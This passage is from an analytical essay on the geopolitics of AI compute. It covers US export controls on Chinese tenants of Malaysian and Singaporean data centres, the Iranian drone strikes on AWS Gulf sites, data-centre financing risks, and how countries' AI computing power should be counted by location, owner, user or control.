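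Blacklisting works faster than the licence deadline. On 23 November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List. Within two days, Malaysia's trade ministry had instructed the investment authority to tell data centres not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026).

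The Malaysian instruction goes further than the American listing. The listing restricts supplies of American goods and technology to the seven companies, but doesn't itself require a data-centre owner in Johor to remove any of them as tenants. Speedmatrix is one of the seven, so if YTL follows the instruction, Alibaba could lose, well before February, the chips that Speedmatrix runs for it.

### How Malaysia and Singapore help, and where they stop

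Since July 2025, Malaysia has required its own permit for moving American AI chips out of the country. The government introduced the requirement after allegations of smuggling. It gives customs officers a legal reason to stop a server on its way to China, but it has no effect on rentals or on the trained models that tenants send home.

Malaysia's public position on Megaspeed changed quickly in November. On the 10th, trade minister Johari Ghani said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's local unit, was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence and no foreign government had made a formal request. Three days later, the ministry said that its visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant did not mean it had cleared the company. It was also checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips. By the 19th, Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix, according to AsiaOne's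 *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

Johari told operators to comply with the new US rule. He also said Malaysia would ask Washington to clarify how licensing works and what the rule means for services to third parties. Malaysia had not yet received evidence that tenants had illegally re-exported chips, and Johari wanted names and shipping records before acting.

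Singapore is more careful to keep American law separate from its own. It does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it lets American officials carry out checks. In June 2025, BIS inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed in Singapore (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). After the November rule, a government spokesperson said that Singapore did "not condone" companies using their links with the country to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The two governments also agreed to work on practical arrangements for Singapore users to keep "trusted access" to advanced American technology.

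Singapore can prosecute people who break its own laws, such as those on false declarations. In February 2025, its police and customs service began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, over server purchases. They found that Alice Huang had knowingly given the police inaccurate information. She received a stern warning and can't re-enter the country, but the authorities saw no basis for further prosecution.

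Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore had asked the US for information during its investigations and that "not all of it was forthcoming" (Wong Pei Ting, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). This is a practical weakness in the whole system, because the host governments that can search a building in Singapore or Johor say they lack information, while the US may have intelligence about where the chips went but needs permission to search. The prime minister said Singapore and the US were working on a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement".

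Both governments have strong reasons to cooperate with Washington, since American suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to either country. Neither has said what it would do if Washington demanded the removal of a lawful Chinese customer without evidence of wrongdoing. Such a demand would be especially awkward for Malaysia, because China was one of its three largest foreign investors in the first nine months of 2026.

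### Drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another came down near a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and water from the fire suppression systems did more damage (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Iran confirmed it had aimed at Amazon's sites, and that the Uptime Institute called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider.

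Amazon's cloud division, AWS, divides each region into at least three "availability zones", no more than 100 kilometres apart, so that one can take over if a fire or power cut disables another. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at the same time. Standard recovery plans had not allowed for that, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

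The attacks disrupted banking, payments, food delivery and ride services. The news publisher EnterpriseAM reported that companies including Careem and Talabat were soon running again. EnterpriseAM's own website came back online after staff moved it to another AWS region and restored missing data by hand from local computers.

Two days after the attack, Chan described the disruption as apparently localised and limited. But Iran hit the sites again, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. By the end of April, AWS said that the UAE region could not reliably support customers' applications. Dawn's *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* reports that AWS suspended the related billing and expected repairs to take several months.

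On 15 September, AWS gave up on restoring anything that customers had stored only in one of the UAE zones, and the Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that customers permanently lost data in both countries. Customers with copies elsewhere could move their work to other regions, as AWS had advised since March.

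An AI developer can protect its weights in the same way, but replacing the chips is much harder. Ordinary websites could move to the 36 AWS regions outside the Middle East, but few companies have 100,000 spare Blackwell chips. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE are in two buildings, so a similar attack there could stop the whole site.

No reports place a large AI training cluster at the damaged Amazon sites, so the attacks are good evidence of what drones do to cloud services but only indirect evidence about training. They do show that a data centre can become a target because of some of its customers, and a start-up using the same building would have no say in that. The US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, though the military did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations.

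AWS has guards, fences and cameras, but they can't stop missiles. The host country is responsible for air defence, and a developer choosing a foreign site depends on it as much as on the power grid. Destroying the machines is also far easier than capturing them. Iran needed only drones to stop the service, but to use the chips it would have needed troops, working power and people who could run them.

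### What the hosts gain

Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all the investment it approved. In 2021 it approved RM1.25 billion, or 0.4% of the total. Few other industries could have grown that fast, which helps explain why Malaysia both courted Chinese tenants and told operators to obey American rules.

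Approved investment is a poor measure of what a country has received. Malaysia's 117 approved projects could eventually draw 23.5 gigawatts, according to Mustaffa. The industry puts existing capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about 6% of that. Many projects will be late or never finished. In Richardson and colleagues' sample, Malaysia had the second-highest rate of reported setbacks, after Russia.

Much of the money that companies spend goes abroad again. At the price Indosat paid, GB200 racks that together use a megawatt cost about $26 million, almost all of which goes to foreign suppliers. The host country keeps construction work, rent, electricity sales, some tax and some permanent jobs. A finished data centre needs technicians and security staff, but far fewer workers than most factories that cost as much. Public figures for jobs and tax are scarce, and the tax depends heavily on the concessions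 the government made to attract the project.

Singapore gains more from trade in chips than from computing. It accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in the 2025 statistics that Tham cites, but only 1% of the chips were in use there, and most never entered the country. Singapore's prime minister expected the new rule to reduce transshipment but thought the country could manage the loss. He was more concerned about chips that local companies and data centres use.

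A host country could gain more if operators had to reserve computing power for local users. The clearest example is the draft agreement of 2025, under which G42 would get a fifth of the UAE's chip imports. No similar share is known for Malaysia. Without one, a Malaysian start-up has to compete with ByteDance for chips and rent them at the market price, even if the data centre is nearby.

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu point out that attracting data centres can make a country's supply of compute more secure but also uses more of its energy, water and land. The security benefit is doubtful if a foreign customer has reserved the chips for the next five years.

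### Who loses money if Chinese tenants leave?

The landlords who rent out 84% of Southeast Asia's data-centre capacity rely mainly on bank loans. If a tenant leaves, the landlord still has to repay the bank.

Since 2023, the region's data centres have raised $48 billion through syndicated loans, in which several banks lend together, according to Garcia Herrero. Southeast Asian banks provided 31% (about $15 billion), European banks 19% and Chinese banks 12%. Only $3.6 billion is known to have gone to projects that get more than 80% of their revenue from Chinese sources, but Garcia Herrero says the figure is low because data are scarce.

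Chinese banks may have much more at stake than their 12% share of the $48 billion in lending. Fifteen of them pledged $18.9 billion, or 64%, of a loan to ByteDance that was reportedly for data centres in Southeast Asia. That is more than three times their share of the $48 billion, so most of the ByteDance loan must be outside that total. Adding it would bring the lending to about $77 billion and the Chinese share to almost a third. ByteDance would still owe the money if it had to abandon the sites, so these banks are relying on the financial health of a very large company and not just on the rent from one building.

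Data-centre owners take losses before their lenders do. Bridge and DayOne, the two biggest operators with ties to China, hold 35% of the combined capacity of the region's ten largest operators. American private equity firms own four of those ten and were considering selling all four, but they will now find it harder to get a good price. YTL Power, which holds YTL's data-centre business, lost RM5.5 billion, an eighth of its market value, in the week the Megaspeed story broke. Investors did not know how much of the company's capacity Megaspeed used.

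An operator may also have to pay for electricity it no longer needs. An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that some operators contracted early for large amounts of power to lock in the price, with half of it meant for Chinese clients, and would owe a penalty for not using it. The former manager also thought up to half of Southeast Asia's signed future capacity "may not happen". One person's estimate is weak evidence, but bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian projects had stalled.

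Empty data centres are a bigger problem for operators than those already filled with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. While chips are scarce, an operator with working chips has a good chance of finding another customer. An operator still waiting for chips may also have to wait for an export licence. Nvidia and the server makers have the least to lose on machines they have already sold.

A bank that repossesses the chips would need a Malaysian permit to take them out of the country, and possibly an American licence too. Its best option would usually be to leave them where they are and rent them to someone else.

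### Could a host use the machines itself?

If Indonesia took over the 32 racks in Jakarta, it would not have INF Tech's weights unless someone had left a copy behind, but it could download an open-weight model. A GB200 rack has about 13 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold several copies of the 2.8-terabyte version of Kimi K3. The government could therefore run a strong chatbot for its ministries on a small part of the cluster.

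Indonesia would also have people who could keep the machines running, since Indosat already does that. Training a new model takes different skills, such as preparing the data and writing the training program, and the INF Tech engineers who have those skills are in Shanghai. Indonesia could hire others and train smaller models, but owning 2,304 Blackwell chips would not by itself give it a frontier AI developer.

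A shortage of spare parts would reduce computing capacity more slowly. If 5% of the chips, or about 115, failed each year, Indonesia could keep most of the racks running for some years by taking parts from the others. Pumps, power supplies and network switches would fail too. Nvidia could also stop providing support and software updates, and the US government could refuse licences for replacements.

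The host country would find it harder to control a cluster that an American cloud company operates. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* warns that a government may think it has a sovereign system while important functions still depend on the vendor's keys, proprietary control software or data centres in another country. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds a similar problem with products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI sell to governments that want more independence. These products can give a government more control over its infrastructure and data, but often they only change the form of its dependence on foreign companies.

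A host government's main reason not to seize a foreign customer's machines is that doing so would frighten all the other foreign customers and give the United States a reason to block new chips. Malaysia's data-centre industry has attracted nearly $100 billion since 2021, about a thousand times what Indosat paid for its racks. A host has less to lose if the United States has already cut off supply and the foreign companies have left, so it is most likely to seize machines late in a dispute.

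A host can also use the chips by renting them. If INF Tech leaves, Indosat could offer its racks to Indonesian universities, companies or ministries, and the new control on Chinese tenants would not apply to them.

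## Should AI capability be counted by the developer's headquarters or by where the chips are?

Counting chips by the developer's headquarters is the better guide to which developers will build the next strong models. Counting by location is more useful for judging what a country could still run if others cut it off. By ChinaTalk's figures, China has about 9% of the world's AI computing power by location and 14% by headquarters.

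### Four ways to count the same chips

Analysts can credit a chip to a country in four ways:

- The location rule credits it to the country where it stands.
- The owner rule credits it to the home country of the company that owns it.
- The user rule credits it to the country where the company using it has its headquarters.
- The control rule credits a country with the chips its developers could keep using if somebody tried to stop them.

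Someone with enough access could look up where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them, but who controls them has to be predicted, and the prediction depends on who is applying the pressure. The predictions in the table are for a serious dispute between Washington and Beijing.

| Cluster | Location | Owner | User | Who would probably keep control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INF Tech's racks in Jakarta | Indonesia | Indonesia | China | Indosat, perhaps without its tenant |
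| ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor | Malaysia | United States | China | Oracle, if Malaysia cooperates |
| Planned chips in Narvik for Microsoft and OpenAI | Norway | Britain | United States | Nscale and its American tenants |
| A Chinese tenant's cluster in Virginia | United States | United States | China | The American owner |

US export law applies a broad form of the user rule to buyers and tenants. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats a company as Chinese if either its headquarters or its ultimate parent is in China, so a company headquartered in Shanghai with an American parent counts as Chinese. If China adopted the equivalent rule for American companies, it would count the same company as American.

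### Which rule do the published counts use?

Country comparisons of AI computing power often go by location. Epoch AI's database of large AI clusters, for example, assigns each cluster to the country where it stands. It has separate fields for owners and significant users, but Epoch AI has filled these in for only 59% of the 482 records, compared with 97% for the country field. To protect its sources, Epoch AI also conceals the names of Chinese systems and rounds their numbers to one significant figure. An outsider therefore can't use the public data to sort China's clusters by user.

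*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the 2025 study by Pilz and co-authors, draws on this data. It puts about 75% of the performance in the United States and 15% in China as of March 2025. The data covers only 10% to 20% of world capacity, so the shares are reliable only if the missing machines are distributed similarly. Richardson and colleagues also object to treating a data centre's location as proof that the host country controls it.

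Epoch AI's data on chip ownership credit chips to their owner, so chips that a developer rents from a cloud company count toward the cloud company's total. The cluster ByteDance rents from Oracle in Johor therefore counts toward Oracle's. The "China" category covers only companies based in mainland China and excludes everything they rent abroad. Smuggled chips appear separately, and only if the reader switches them on. With ChinaTalk's numbers for legal imports and Huawei chips, this definition gives China about 1.16 million H100e, well below even the count by location.

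Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts chips by user. OpenAI, which owns very little hardware, comes first with a median estimate of 1.74 million H100e in December 2025, followed by Google DeepMind at 1.58 million, Anthropic at 1.19 million, Meta's frontier lab at 1.0 million and SpaceXAI at 0.6 million. All five are American or have American parents, so these estimates can't be used to compare the United States with China.

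Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts data centres by location, but assigns an AI model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works for an institution based there. A model whose paper has authors at institutions based in Beijing and Seattle can count for both China and the United States, regardless of where the developer trained it.

Counts by headquarters can depend heavily on how they treat subsidiaries. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its ultimate parent is in California. The AI Index files DeepMind's research under Google, which it credits with 12 notable models in 2025, and it credits Britain with one. Counting strictly by the developer's own headquarters would give Britain more.

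ChinaTalk's total comes closest to counting China's chips by who uses them. It adds the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad to the chips inside the country, but it does not subtract any that foreign customers may be using in China.

### What the choice does to China's share

ChinaTalk's estimates for legal imports, smuggled chips and Chinese-made chips add up to the count by location. Adding the chips rented abroad gives the count by user. In millions of H100e:

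By location: 0.460 + 0.452 + 0.904 ≈ 1.82

By user: 1.816 + 1.026 ≈ 2.84

ChinaTalk cites a world total of 20 million H100e, which makes China's share about 9% by location and 14% by user. The user share would be 12% at the low end of ChinaTalk's range for rented chips and 18% at the high end. The location share is also uncertain, and would be 10% (2.02 million H100e) with the higher smuggling estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

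The world total may be incomplete. It covers the leading chip designers, and King's breakdown of a total of about 20 million includes chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon but none from Huawei. If all 904,000 H100e of Chinese-made chips were missing, the true total would be 20.9 million and China's shares would be 8.7% and 13.6%. Older chips may also be missing. Stanford HAI gives a lower total, 17.1 million, based on Epoch AI data that start in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for other makers. With that total, China's shares would be 10.6% and 16.6%.

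The dates also differ slightly, because the 20 million is for chips sold by the end of 2025 and ChinaTalk published its count in April 2026. But China's count by user is 56% higher than its count by location, whatever the world total is.

The control rule needs one more number. Let *r* be the share of rented computing power that Chinese developers could still use after a cut-off, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Then:

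usable compute = 1.82 + 1.03*r* million H100e

The table is an illustration, since nobody knows *r*.

| Share of rentals that survives (*r*) | Usable compute, H100e | Share of 20 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.82 million | 9% |
| 0.5 | 2.33 million | 12% |
| 1 | 2.84 million | 14% |

The control rule matches the location rule at *r* = 0 and the user rule at *r* = 1. Each 0.1 increase in *r* changes the count by about 103,000 H100e, equivalent to nearly 18 clusters the size of INF Tech's.

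The value of *r* would differ between landlords. If Indosat cut INF Tech back to the 300 chips that the November rule allows without a licence, *r* for that cluster would be about 0.13. A landlord that expected no more American chips anyway might keep all its Chinese tenants. *r* could also be high in December and low in March, after the February deadline for licences.

The formula also assumes that every chip in China keeps working. In a long dispute, this would overstate the computing power available there, because about half of it comes from imported or smuggled chips for which parts and support would be hard to get.

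### The case for headquarters

A developer can copy a finished model home within hours, and the foreign cluster's operator then has no further claim on it. The developer's engineers also keep what they learned about which training methods failed, and will use it on the next cluster, wherever that is. Customers pay the developer for the model, and the developer pays the operator rent.

OpenAI is the best example of the problem with crediting chips to their owner instead of their user. An owner count credits nearly all the chips behind ChatGPT to companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. These companies do own the chips, but it would be odd to conclude that OpenAI has almost no AI capability. INF Tech's position in Jakarta is similar, except that the company it rents from is in another country and depends on a hostile government for new chips.

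That exception is the main weakness of the case for counting by headquarters. The next model needs a cluster too, so some of the capability this method credits to China, such as Moonshot's pace of releases, lasts only as long as the leases.

### The case for location

In a crisis, the people who physically control a data centre have an advantage over a developer renting its chips from thousands of kilometres away. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* points out that export controls, sanctions and dependence on a few platforms have already shown how outside decisions can restrict access to computing power. The developer can't quickly move its work elsewhere, because a large cluster needs power and cooling that another site may not have.

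*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that governments are increasingly interested in the vulnerabilities that depending on foreign compute may create. Many have responded by paying for data centres at home. This makes sense if having the chips within its borders gives a government control over them, but foreign companies often run these data centres.

Companies from the host country were known to operate only 11%, by value, of the projects outside the United States and China in Richardson and colleagues' sample. The true share may be higher, because many projects had no identified operator. In 26 countries, American companies accounted for all the investment that the study could link to an American or Chinese operator, and in eight others, Chinese companies did.

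Location therefore measures control fairly well for the United States and China, where domestic companies run most of the machines and know how to use them. It works badly for Malaysia, whose government could shut down Oracle's data centre in Johor but could not easily use the machines to build its own model. Being able to stop somebody else's work is only part of what people mean by AI capability.

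### Three hard cases

#### A company that moves its headquarters

Manus, a start-up founded in Beijing, makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. In July 2025 it announced it had moved its office to Singapore. In December, Meta announced it was buying the company for a reported $2 billion. Gordon (2026), in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, asks whether Manus was Chinese, Singaporean or both, and suggests that moving to Singapore could have helped it get Nvidia's advanced chips.

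The Chinese government still claimed authority over the sale. On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning agency, blocked Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the companies to undo it. Meta had completed the purchase four months earlier, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). Manus employees had already joined Meta's AI team, and the Financial Times reported that China had barred the two co-founders from leaving the country.

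The ban forced Manus to cancel the sale in August (CNA, *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*, 2026). By early September the company was independent again under its original founders (TechNode, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*, 2026).

A strict count by headquarters and parent company would have moved Manus from China to Singapore, then to the United States, then out again, in about 14 months, even if all the chips it used had stayed in the same racks. The count would also have left out the most important fact, that Beijing kept enough power over the founders to reverse a completed sale.

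The law firm O'Melveny concludes that moving a company's legal seat does not end Chinese scrutiny if its core technology, founders or research infrastructure come from mainland China or remain linked to it. It is unclear how completely Manus had left China. O'Melveny describes Manus as dismantling its Chinese operations in the summer of 2025, but Gordon reports that Meta was still promising in December to shut them down.

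Manus's ownership may change again. Dina (2026), in *Tencent in talks to become Manus' largest shareholder*, reported in July that Chinese backers were arranging to take Manus back from Meta. Manus raised $500 million in October, and Yu (2026), in *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset*, places it in China's market again. If Tencent gained control, American export law would treat Manus as Chinese even with a Singapore headquarters. But Tencent could become the largest shareholder while owning much less than half of the company, so the size of its stake matters.

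The Manus case is a good reason to look at a developer's parent company, founders and research staff as well as its registered address. It is a weaker reason to count by location, because no one could have told from the location of Manus's chips whether Beijing could stop the sale either. Gordon thinks Chinese founders may begin setting up their companies overseas, in which case a headquarters count would miss them from the start.

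#### A model that anyone can download

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, so a company in Texas or a ministry in Jakarta can run the model without asking Moonshot. The user rule is still a sensible way to decide who could train such a model. But anyone with enough chips for inference can now use it, so the location and ownership of the chips matter more than Moonshot's headquarters when counting who has that ability.

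Unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release for notable models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The most common was through the developer's own service, where the developer can withdraw access.

Developers that publish a model's weights rarely release everything others would need to build the next model. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code. The training data and the team usually stay with the developer too. A country with many inference chips could therefore run this year's open models at scale and still depend on foreign companies for next year's.

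#### A Chinese company renting in Virginia

These chips are in the United States and American-owned, but their users are Chinese. ChinaTalk's estimate of rented computing power includes a range for such rentals, so some of the 14% may be in the United States.

A forecast can reasonably count chips that Chinese companies rent in the United States towards China's capability. The tenant can train a model in Virginia and take it home just as it could from Jakarta, and the export rules do not generally require the owner to get a licence. In a serious dispute, the same chips would be worth almost nothing to China, because the US government would have legal authority over the building, the operator and the hardware, and would need no help from another country to cut off access. Assuming *r* = 0 for these rentals is therefore reasonable, while in Jakarta or Johor *r* depends on several parties.

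### Domestic product and national product

Economists have a similar choice. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces within its borders, whoever owns the factories. Gross national income (GNI), formerly called gross national product, measures what a country's residents earn, including from property abroad. A Japanese-owned car plant in Kentucky adds to American GDP, while its profits are part of Japan's national income.

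GDP resembles the location rule, while GNI is closer to the owner rule than to the user rule. When INF Tech pays Indosat, the national accounts record an Indonesian export of services and a Chinese import. INF Tech gets the use of the machines, but their output does not become part of China's national product. The user rule is more like some carbon accounts, which assign the emissions from making a product to the country that consumes it.

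The comparison fails in other ways too. GDP and GNI measure flows of money over a year, whereas H100e measures a stock of equipment that may be idle. Any number of countries can run copies of the same model, whereas two people can't spend the same dollar of income. The control rule is meant to show who could cut off a supply in a crisis, which national accounts are not designed to do.

Statisticians' experience is still useful here. Ireland's GDP jumped by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved intellectual property there. Alongside GDP, its statistics office now publishes a modified version of national income that excludes, among other things, the profits of companies that moved their headquarters to Ireland. Publishing a second figure in this way would be a sensible way to treat companies like Manus.

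### Which rule suits which question?

To forecast the next strong model, an analyst should count computing power by who uses it, preferably by developer rather than country. A country's total can be large because many companies each have a small amount. OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100 equivalents nearly equal all the computing power inside China, based on ChinaTalk's figures for China.

The five developers in Epoch AI's list used about 6.1 million H100e in December 2025, a little over twice ChinaTalk's total for all of China when chips are counted by user. The gap between the two countries' frontier developers is probably wider, because the Chinese total also includes chips for surveillance, recommendation systems and ordinary business software. A good forecast would also separate computing power used for research from computing power used to serve customers. OpenAI split its computing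 power about evenly between the two in 2025, so it used around 0.9 million H100e to make new models.

The control rule is the right one for measuring wartime resilience. For China, the 1.82 million H100e at home is a reasonable starting point, with little or nothing added for rentals if the opponent is the United States. The source of the chips matters more the longer a war lasts. According to Epoch AI, Huawei passed Nvidia within the past year to become China's largest source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed, which should make the home stock easier to maintain.

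The United States also depends on foreign chip production. According to Stanford HAI, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, though its American expansion began operating in 2025. If a war closed the factories in Taiwan, the United States would keep the large stock of chips it already has but struggle to add to it.

To enforce export law, officials can take the user rule from the law itself. They need a much narrower total than a national one, because the limit Morrison Foerster describes applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones. They also need to know the location and the operator, because an inspector has to visit a building and someone has to hand over the customer records.

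An international agreement to limit large training runs would need to record both where chips are and who uses them. Inspectors can find and visit buildings more easily than they can trace corporate ownership, so the natural first step is for each country to declare every large cluster on its territory. But if only the United States and China signed, and each declared only the chips on its own soil, INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta would appear in neither declaration. If each also declared the chips its companies use elsewhere, the Jakarta cluster would appear once, but a cluster in Virginia rented by a Chinese company would appear twice.

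If two countries both declare the same cluster, an inspector can check one declaration against the other. The double entry causes harm only if someone adds the declarations together to see whether the parties are within a limit. To prevent double counting, each cluster would need a single identifier linked to its location, owner and main user. Richardson and colleagues note that data-centre operators could keep such records and help to verify what AI companies have promised. This would depend on operators being honest about their best customers, so inspectors would want some way to check what they report.

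### Who is ahead in the AI race?

Claims that one country leads often mix these rules, and the size of the lead depends heavily on the measure.

| Measure | Rule | United States compared with China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance of large AI clusters, March 2025 | Location | 5 to 1 |
| Data centres of all kinds, 2025 | Location | 12 to 1 |
| AI computing power owned, projected for 2026 | Owner | More than 20 to 1 |
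| Notable models released in 2025 | Authors' institutions | 5 to 3 |
| Best model, March 2026 | Developer | Ahead by 2.7% |

The ratio for clusters comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and the one for ownership comes from King, who puts China's total at less than 5% of America's. The counting rule explains only part of the difference between the two ratios, because their dates and methods also differ. The other figures come from the AI Index, the last of them via MeriTalk. The number of data centres is the least informative figure. The United States has 5,427 and China 449, but Germany and Britain each have more than 500, and few people think either is ahead of China in AI. Stanford HAI warns that the count ignores the size of the buildings and what is in them.

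Adding shares from different counts is another mistake. King writes that cloud companies with American headquarters account for about 16 million of the world's 20 million H100e, or 80%. ChinaTalk's figures give Chinese users 14%. These shares can't be added to get 94%, because both include chips that Oracle owns and ByteDance uses. The overlap could be as large as the whole rented stock, about 5% of the world total. The 80% is also too high for American companies alone, since King's 16 million includes a group of "other" owners, and Epoch AI lists the British company Nscale among the neoclouds in that group.

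The United States and China can both correctly count ByteDance's cluster in Johor, Malaysia, toward their AI strength. Oracle earns money from the cluster and the US government has leverage over it, while ByteDance gets the models. But it is a mistake to count the same chips as an advantage for each country over the other at once.

The United States has more AI computing power than China whether chips are counted by location, owner or user, and the five developers alone put it ahead by user. The same is almost certainly true by control, since China's rented chips are the part most exposed to American pressure. The claim that Chinese developers achieve nearly the same results with far less hardware is less secure if it counts only the chips inside China, because that leaves out more than a third of the computing power that ChinaTalk thinks those developers can use.
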